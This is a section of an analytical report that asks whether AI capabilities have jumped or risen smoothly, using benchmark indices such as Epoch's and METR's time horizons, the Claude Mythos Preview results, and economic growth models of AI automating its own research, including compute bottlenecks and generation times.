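Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jumps were caused by the scoring. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps involved one of two scoring rules. One rule requires the answer to match exactly, and the other requires the model to put the right option first. Neither gives credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance improved smoothly with model size.

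Gao's point about ten-step tasks explains how this happens. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 75% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Accuracy on each step (left column) rises five points per row. Accuracy on whole problems (right column) rises 3 points with the first improvement and 25 with the last. Tests with few questions exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will probably fail every problem on a 20-question test, so it appears to have no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues used larger test sets and found some ability in small models that had seemed to have none.

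The usual reply is that people care about the all-or-nothing score. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one bad line may not run. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that for a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would transform the world, and raising the rate after that matters much less. A small change in score can therefore mean a large change in what a model is useful for, or the reverse. The post concludes that benchmarks can show which model is more capable, but not by how much.

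Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that developers could often have seen an ability coming if they had measured partial success, but users will still experience its arrival as sudden. Developers also can't measure partial success on a dangerous task until they have worked out its steps.

### Predicting averages

Average scores across many tasks are much easier to predict than scores on individual tasks. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) studied models spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, and tried to predict performance at ten times the compute from the results of smaller training runs. The predictions missed by an average of about 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult tests, and about 18 points for individual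 tasks.

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared models from different developers in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). A few underlying factors explained nearly all the variation in the models' test scores. Within each family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, although the same compute raised them more in some families than in others. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these factors, and the weaker models' results were enough to predict where the stronger models would fall on it.

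This is the best direct evidence that progress has been smooth relative to inputs. It covers models up to about 2024 whose training compute outsiders knew or could estimate. For the leading models since then, most of the evidence measures progress over time rather than relative to inputs.

### Two measures of general ability

A single test stops being useful once models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty. A model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, and its expected score rises along an S-curve as its ability increases. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the method can put old, easy tests and new, hard ones on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

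METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert would need, not how long the model takes. The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR thinks their lengths correspond to the time a new hire would need, not someone who already knows the project.

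In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The slowest of these rates amounts to less than fourfold growth a year, and the fastest to about seventeenfold.

These figures depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Between those two models, the horizon doubled every 187 days on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones. METR also had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. The problem is worse for the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

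How progress looks also depends on the choice of scale. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, a steady gain of 14 points a year on the index equals about a sevenfold annual increase in task length. The same progress is a straight line on the index and an exponential in task length, and neither is its true shape.

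### The speed-up of 2024

Progress has become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's measure in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models (the "thinking" models described earlier). The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well, so the data could not rule out a trend that gets steeper every year.

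The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them much for such conditions. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically checking their answers and rewarding correct ones. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index suggests.

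The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump in this period. Epoch AI now puts the trend at 6 index points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, which is roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The index's margin of error for a single model is about three points either way.

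It is less clear whether this was also a jump relative to inputs. Developers were spending more compute on each answer and more on reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards correct answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the fast growth in task length to this increase in reinforcement learning. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up too large a share of spending to keep increasing so quickly. If that is right, most of the speedup came from greater inputs. But it also implies that reinforcement learning was at first a small part of training spending, so the initial gain may have been large relative to the money spent on it. Reasoning models were probably a modest jump relative to training compute, and a smaller one if we also count the compute they use to answer questions.

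### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had begun to improve faster. The finding appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on that model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had built its own version of Epoch AI's index, which covered about 300 models and used hundreds of tests, most of them internal. It fitted two straight lines to the scores of its best models, and the size of the speed-up depended on where the first line ended and the second began. With the break at Opus 4.5, the yearly gain rose from 15.5 points to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Anthropic therefore gives the speed-up as between 1.86 and 4.3 times.

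The higher figure means very little. It depends on the scores of two models released two months apart, so a three-point error in either score would change the slope by about 18 points a year. Such an error is quite possible, because most of the tests were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also warns that another reasonable selection of tests could raise or lower the model's score.

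Measuring how far the model was above the earlier trend line is more informative. Anthropic did this in its system card for Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The line through its earlier models rose 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the normal error. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that straight-line trends were still holding.

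Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than this suggests. It was a cheaper model that Anthropic must have developed largely alongside Mythos Preview, so it had little chance to benefit from any help Mythos Preview could give. Its score shows that progress had not sped up across Anthropic's whole range of models, but not whether it would speed up with the next frontier model.

Mythos Preview looks less exceptional when compared with the rest of the industry. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports an outside estimate that its score converts to about 161 on Epoch AI's own scale, which he thinks is slightly too high. The industry's trend line was at about 159.5 in the week of the announcement. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had been two points below the line in February, so part of the gain Anthropic measured came from catching up with the industry. Two weeks after the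 announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

METR's time-horizon measure cannot settle whether capabilities have jumped. When METR added an early result for Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. According to the website Globaia, METR's longest figure, from April, is roughly 17 hours. Todd puts Opus 4.6 at 14 hours in February, and if horizons double every 89 days, that would have grown to about 22 hours by the time Mythos Preview was announced. These figures show no sign of a jump, but a test with so few long tasks could easily miss one.

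### Why Mythos Preview was ahead

Anthropic says it can confidently credit the gains it has identified to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic could not publish the details, but it shared more of them with outside reviewers. Staff reported being about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, but Anthropic argues that this could not explain the model's own score, because the model was built with help from earlier models.

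This is evidence against a self-improvement loop, but not against a jump relative to inputs, because a human insight could cause such a jump, as in case B of the earlier example.

Todd thinks the most likely explanations for Mythos Preview's apparent jump are chance, catching up, and an unusually large training run. The model cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Zvi also points to its size and adds that Anthropic probably tested it later in its development than it tests other models, which would make it look further ahead of schedule than it was.

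Compute and algorithms together improve ten- to thirtyfold a year, so five times as much compute is equivalent to six to eight months of ordinary progress. Todd reads Anthropic's graph as showing about six months of progress in two. A fivefold larger training run could therefore explain the whole gain without any jump relative to inputs, though a model's price is only a rough guide to its size and training cost. Anthropic's account and Todd's are also compatible, because a research advance may have made a larger model worth training.

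### Jumps in particular abilities

Mythos Preview stands out much more in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance at developing exploits, programs that turn a software weakness into a working attack. According to the system card, Opus 4.6 exploited known Firefox bugs only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned this task into a formal test, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, but it still did better than earlier models when Anthropic removed those bugs from the test.

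On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, scores rose only from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. Reproducing a vulnerability is one part of an attack. To produce a working exploit, the model must also choose a suitable bug, gain control of the computer's memory and run its own code, and a failure at any step spoils the attempt. This looks like the effect shown in the ten-step table, where fairly ordinary gains on each step turn a rare success into a routine one.

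The same thing may have happened in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, and Epoch AI had revised the benchmark, so the Opus 4.5 and Fable 5 scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, judged by this test alone, AI went from failing to near mastery within months, while the general index rose by about 12 points.

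Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what it could do to software. No one could have foreseen those abilities from a general capability index that stayed close to its trend.

### Later models

If Mythos Preview had begun a much steeper trend, the next models should have continued it. Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. In June the company released a new model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners.

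Starting from Todd's figure of 161 in April, a gain of 67.4 points a year would have taken the best score to almost 173 by the release of Fable 5. A gain of 28.8 a year would have taken it to 166, and Epoch AI's usual gain of 14 a year to a little over 163. Fable 5 scored 162.5. Anthropic's scale differs somewhat from Epoch AI's, but the difference is too small to make that score consistent with a gain of 67.4 points a year.

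Epoch AI's trend line for that day was 162.0, so Fable 5 was almost exactly on it. This is partly circular, since Epoch AI used Fable 5's score to fit the line. Progress over the next two months was, if anything, slow. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also reports that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. By mid-August the trend predicted 164.5, but no model had beaten Fable 5's score.

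The models released in the autumn more than made up the difference. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares the model with others, gives 173 as the highest score of any tracked model, so GPT-6, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each scored at most 173. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second when the model came out.

The record score of 173 needs a small correction because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. Recalculation raised Opus 4.7 from 155.9 to 157, so the record is equivalent to about 172 on the scale of the September forecast. That forecast was 168.8 for early December, with a 90% range of 165 to 175. A score of 172 is within the range for any model released from October onwards, and slightly above it for one released in September. The record was three to six months ahead of the trend, depending on the release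 date.

### Time or inputs

The table shows how far each of these candidates was above the previous trend, and how many months of progress at that trend's rate would cover the gap.

| Release | Points above trend | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 4.7 | 9 months |
| Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's index | 5.8 | 5 months |
| Mythos Preview, on Epoch AI's index (estimate) | 1.5 | 5 to 6 weeks |
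| Fable 5 | 0.5 | 2 weeks |
| Best score by late 2026 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 6 months |

None of these comes near AI Impacts' standard of a ten-year jump, which at 14 points a year would be 140 points. The whole rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5 was only 36 points. A two-year jump would be 28 points, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and would overwhelm any company's preparations. No public release has made even a two-year jump on these general measures.

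Unreleased models may be further ahead, particularly since METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic estimated that progress there had roughly doubled. The index also records models only when they are released, so steady progress can look like a jump when releases are infrequent.

It is harder to tell whether capabilities have jumped relative to inputs. Where researchers knew the training compute, as Owen and Ruan and colleagues mostly did, general ability rose smoothly with it. Leading companies now keep secret how much compute, data and research effort go into their models, so outsiders can't plot the same curve for Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that is on the trend over time could still be a jump relative to inputs if its developer had a breakthrough in a year when it spent unusually little. That seems unlikely while spending is rising so fast. The reasoning models of 2024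 remain the most plausible exception, and their lead amounted to less than a year of progress.

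## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Outsiders can calculate where different relationships between effort and progress would lead, even though they can't plot the newest AI models against the inputs used to build them. Most who do this start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how ideas drive economic growth. The equation turns Yudkowsky's argument about returns on reinvestment into a comparison of two numbers.

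### The growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that the same chips do twice as much AI work when *A* doubles. Let *E* be research effort and *g* the relative growth rate of *A*. (When *g* is 1 per year, *A* doubles about every eight months.) The equation is

g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as much effort raises the pace by only 52%. The exponent β allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* lowers the pace by 24% unless effort grows.

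To keep the pace constant while *A* doubles, E^λ must grow by a factor of 2^β, so *E* must grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), which is a 59% increase with these exponents. Each doubling of effort therefore supports λ/β = 1.5 doublings of efficiency. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research effort.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling *A* doubles the number of artificial researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

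g = c × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is the same as *r* being above 1.

A little more algebra shows how quickly. Write *s* for λ − β, and choose units so that *A* and *g* both start at 1, which makes g = A^s. In a short time Δt, *A* grows by the fraction g × Δt. Raising a number to the power *s* multiplies any small percentage change by *s*, so *g* grows by the fraction s × g × Δt. Its reciprocal, 1/g, shrinks by the same fraction, which is an amount of (1/g) × s × g × Δt, or just s × Δt. Because *g* cancels out, 1/g falls by *s* every year, and

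g = 1/(1 − s × t)

When λ = 0.6, setting β to 0.4 gives *r* = 1.5 and g = 1/(1 − 0.2t), and setting β to 0.8 gives *r* = 0.75 and g = 1/(1 + 0.2t).

| Years | Pace if r = 1.5 | Efficiency if r = 1.5 | Pace if r = 0.75 | Efficiency if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 32 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3,125 | 0.56 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 100,000 | 0.53 | 25 |
| 5 | infinite | infinite | 0.50 | 32 |

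In the first case, progress after four and a half years is ten times as fast as at the start, and efficiency has grown 100,000-fold. In the second, the rate of progress has halved after five years, although efficiency has still grown 32-fold. The second loop would need 45 years to reach a 100,000-fold gain.

The speed depends on the gap between the exponents as well as their ratio. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but the gap is only 0.1, and reaching the tenfold pace takes nine years.

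Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinite pace at year five. Such a model can describe much of the rise and then fail as efficiency approaches some limit, but nobody knows where that limit is. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could still grow by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. Even the low end, a millionfold increase, would allow everything in the table up to the last row.

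### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) measured effort by the number of tests a day, and efficiency by how much less computing the program needed to play equally well. It estimates *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This suggests that the loop fades, but the estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1.

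A quicker method, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing, gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year while testing grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4. This method is reliable only if both have grown steadily for long enough that the difficulty of finding ideas has caught up with the effort. Stockfish did not meet that condition, and the method made a feedback loop that probably fades look strongly explosive.

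For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate, which they combined with broad starting assumptions about the exponents. Their central estimates range from 1.08 for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to 3.54 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Only the estimate for the logic programs has a 90% range entirely above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to AI itself. They found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The range for language models is entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21), but the other two ranges include 1.

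These figures measure effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Leaving out such contributions can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the uncounted effort grew faster or slower than the counted effort.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort by one company's inputs. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew at 1.15. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts *r* at about 0.96. So measuring effort in a different but reasonable way is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

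Predicting when an explosion would happen is also difficult because, when effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data can pin down the ratio of λ to β but almost nothing about either separately. Erdil and colleagues give a severe example, using figures for American productivity and research from 1948 to 2014. The two series move so closely together that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. The researchers could not even rule out that this measure of research had no effect on productivity.

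### How soon progress could be ten times faster

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses these estimates to calculate a timetable. The paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It calculates that if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed the work, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

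Chan and colleagues' 17 months is about a third of the four and a half years in the first case in the table, for two reasons. They start from software efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months, which makes *g* about 1.85 per year instead of 1. They also average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The gap between the exponents is then 0.39 instead of 0.2, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. The faster start alone would shorten the four and a half years to about 2.4, and the wider gap alone would shorten it to 2.3. Together they give 15 months by the formula above. Chan and colleagues get 17 because they add up nine whole doublings, slightly more than they need, and hold the pace constant within each.

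The weak part of this estimate is its λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as others join. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to problems with the data, though they hope that the ratio is still about right. If we keep the same ratio but lower λ to 1, the tenfold pace takes 21 months. With λ at 0.6, it takes almost three years, and efficiency has to grow nearly a millionfold, compared with about 360-fold when λ is 1.40. The evidence therefore supports "within a few years" better than "within 18 months", even for someone who accepts the model and the estimated *r*.

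The calculation also simplifies in the opposite direction by starting at today's pace, as if the artificial workforce were initially no more productive than the human one. But Chan and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. If research effort rose a thousandfold as soon as AI took over, a λ of 0.6 would make progress 63 times faster. Automation will probably arrive in stages, so some of that gain should come earlier, and much of it may be lost if the new researchers have to wait for chips.

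Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true *r* may be higher or lower than the estimates. All the data come from years in which training compute grew rapidly, and some software advances only help much at large scale. The Transformer, for example, helps much more in big training runs than in small ones. Progress that seemed to come from better software may therefore have depended on the extra chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after the initial training, which have become a large part of the work.

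### The compute bottleneck

Experiments need chips as well as researchers, but the equation so far omits chips. Ho and Whitfill correct this simply by assuming that effort is proportional to compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3), which roughly matches how OpenAI divides its research spending. If compute is fixed, doubling labour then raises effort by only 26%. The effective returns fall to a third of *r*, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and the model no longer predicts an explosion.

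That formula assumes that thinking can replace computing to a particular degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that degree by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the cost of renting chips. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a firm uses σ% more compute per worker. Compute and labour can largely replace each other when σ is above 1, but a shortage of either holds back the whole project when σ is below 1.

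Their first version counts raw computing power. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff, and the firms bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending. Firms behave this way when they can replace one input with another, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

The second version counts the experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest model needs ten times as many calculations as before, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. At the four firms, experiments of that size became more expensive relative to wages, but the firms still spent a growing share of their money on them, as would be expected if researchers couldn't easily replace experiments. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.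 A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same spending can suggest either that research labor can replace compute or that it needs compute to be useful, depending on how large experiments must be. If small experiments show what will work in large models, raw compute is the right measure, and the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If experiments must be near full size, fixed compute caps useful research effort, and explosive growth would require a negative β, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

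The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, since it implies that each firm's supply of full-size experiments never changed. The first estimate is also fragile, because it dropped to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this more directly by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each group discovers.

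More efficient software might also ease the bottleneck by itself, since it lets the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu answer that it also allows proportionally larger training runs, so the number of full-size experiments stays the same. That is true if the company uses every gain to build a bigger model, but it could instead keep its best model's ability constant and look for ways to reach that level with less computing power. The numbers of experiments and researchers would then grow together, and the original condition would apply again even if neither could replace the other. The result would be an explosion in AI's efficiency, and only indirectly in its capability.

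Even if fixed compute caps the speed of software progress, the cap might be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that, under a standard formula with σ at about 0.83, unlimited AI labour on fixed compute would make software progress about 30 times faster. The cap is very sensitive to σ. If compute and labour start with equal weight, it is about 32 times the original speed when σ is 0.83, four times at 0.67 and twice at 0.5.

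A thirtyfold pace would not last, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while effort stayed constant. But if the pace jumped from 1 to 30 and β were 0.4, the first year would bring more than six years of progress at the old rate, and the pace would have fallen to 2.3 by the end of it. This loop fizzles in the mathematical sense, though it would still count as a short intelligence explosion in the usual sense of years of advances in months. A compute bottleneck therefore has to be severe, with σ well below 0.8, to rule out a dangerous burst.

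### Models with several loops

The equation assumes that AI already does all the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model also covered the period before that. In the model, AI's abilities depend on the computing power used in training, and automation speeds up the economy and research on both chips and software. Its median forecast was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them. The model predates today's coding agents, so it is now more useful for understanding how these feedback loops interact than as a prediction.

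In 2026, Davidson and three economists published a more general theory in which several technologies help improve one another. Two feedback loops that would each fade alone can then produce explosive growth together. Suppose a doubling of effort brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, and each kind of doubling doubles the artificial workforce. The workforce then doubles 1.2 times for every doubling of effort, which is above the threshold for an explosion. According to Chan and colleagues, the theory implies that fast enough automation of both kinds of research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. Such an explosion would probably start slowly because new chips, unlike software, need factories.

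*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws these relationships as a network of arrows. Each arrow has a strength, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. A loop's strength is the product of its arrows' strengths, and progress accelerates without outside help if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.5%. That loop has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If β is 0.4, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones adds 0.6, and the total is exactly 1. If either arrow were weaker, for instance because people still have to choose which experiments to run, the total would fall below 1 and the feedback would fade.

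Cunningham and colleagues then compare this condition with rough data. For progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. At 14 points a year, research productivity would multiply by 3.3 annually, compared with the factor of 7 required. They conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gap seemed to be closing. Because the 9% relies on engineers' own reports, it could be wrong by enough to affect this conclusion. The next section covers the evidence from inside companies.

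Their model also separates the skills that improve AI from the broader ones that affect the rest of the world. A company might get much better at optimising its own training code while its products improved more slowly in medicine or law. Whether this counted as an explosion or as ordinary progress would depend on which skills were measured.

All these models need some way to convert better AI into more research, and most treat better AI as a larger number of researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks, so more copies of a mediocre researcher can't substitute for a researcher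 who can do something new. The objection could make an explosion more or less likely, because greater intelligence may be worth far more than greater numbers but may also be much harder to increase.

Adding researchers can also speed up progress only so much because some discoveries have to wait for others. Jones's equation leaves out this limit, so it allows enough researchers to produce any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version that includes the limit. As Ho and Whitfill describe it, the benefit of extra effort depends on how good the software already is, so effort that runs far ahead of the software adds almost nothing. Economists developed the original equation for economies in which research grew by a few percent a year. Trammell's version seems more realistic for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years, but it is harder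 to fit to data.

### The time for one trip round the loop

Ord examines what it would take for growth to head towards infinity at a definite date, as it does in the first worked case. He defines *r* differently from this report, as the exponent in the equation for the absolute growth of *A*. That exponent equals 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the case where *r* is 1.5 here has an *r* of 1.2 in his paper, and the case where it is 0.75 here has an *r* of 0.8.

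When the equation uses a power of *A*, any growth that outpaces every exponential also reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this results from the choice of formula and isn't true of all such growth. In the first worked case, each doubling of efficiency takes 87% as long as the one before. The first takes about 0.65 years, so the total never exceeds five years, however many doublings follow. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the number of doublings so far, doublings still get faster without limit, so growth eventually overtakes any exponential. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next take roughly half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, and these times add up without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

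Growth could be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time if each artificial researcher benefited slightly from the others' discoveries, so that each one's contribution was proportional to the logarithm of their number. Ord admits that this requires a narrow range of conditions, which any duplication of work could upset. Growth that stays finite becomes much more likely once the model includes the time that each improvement takes.

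An AI has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, ability can't reach infinity by any date, no matter how large each improvement is. For example, an AI that started with an ability of 2 and squared it every year would go to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, but its ability would still be finite after any number of years.

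A graph of capability against time becomes vertical only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Times of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on add up to one year, but times of one, a half, a third, a quarter and so on grow without limit when added together. If the times shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, and adding a single point per generation is enough.

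Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI takes over the design of faster computers when speeds are doubling every two years. Each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, so speeds become infinite after four years. In reality, new production processes for chips would still take years.

Software loops are shorter, but the shortest ones seem the least powerful. An AI can rewrite the program that manages its own tasks in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Improving the initial training takes months, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. They also note that improving one model repeatedly after its main training might avoid part of the delay, but it is unknown how far that can go.

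Ord therefore expects an explosion to have four stages. Growth would start at the pace of human research, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and shortens the loop. It would settle into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally slow as the technology approaches its limits. Only the accelerating stage would look like the runaway curve in the worked example.

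This makes an explosion somewhat less extreme than in the simple equation, but no easier to control. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also suggests governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than *r*.

Measurements during the acceleration would not show how it ends. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fits a curve that never reaches infinity in finite time. A measured *r* above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but only over the measured range of abilities. Even a measure that did reach infinity might mean little, because it may cover only a narrow set of tasks. If an AI makes fewer and fewer mistakes on such a set, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, but the AI may still be unable to do anything outside that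 set.

### Jumps in a smooth model

These equations produce case A, in which effort multiplies and progress follows. Because they keep efficiency on a fixed curve against research effort, they produce case B, a jump relative to inputs, only if someone changes *c*, λ or β partway through. A new paradigm of the kind Byrnes expects might multiply *c* by a hundred, but the equations don't give the probability or date of such a change.

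In these models, progress can speed up suddenly. An AI that learns the last research step people still do could push the loop past the threshold within a single release. Efficiency would continue from the same level but rise much faster. If each generation took a long time to develop, the rise would have visible steps.

In 2020, the efficiency of the chess engine Stockfish jumped when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Ordinary random variation could not explain this jump in Erdil and colleagues' data, so they used a model that allows occasional large jumps, but few of its simulated histories contained one as big as the 2020 jump. When they fitted the model only to data from before the jump, the fit gave almost no sign that large jumps could happen.

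## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

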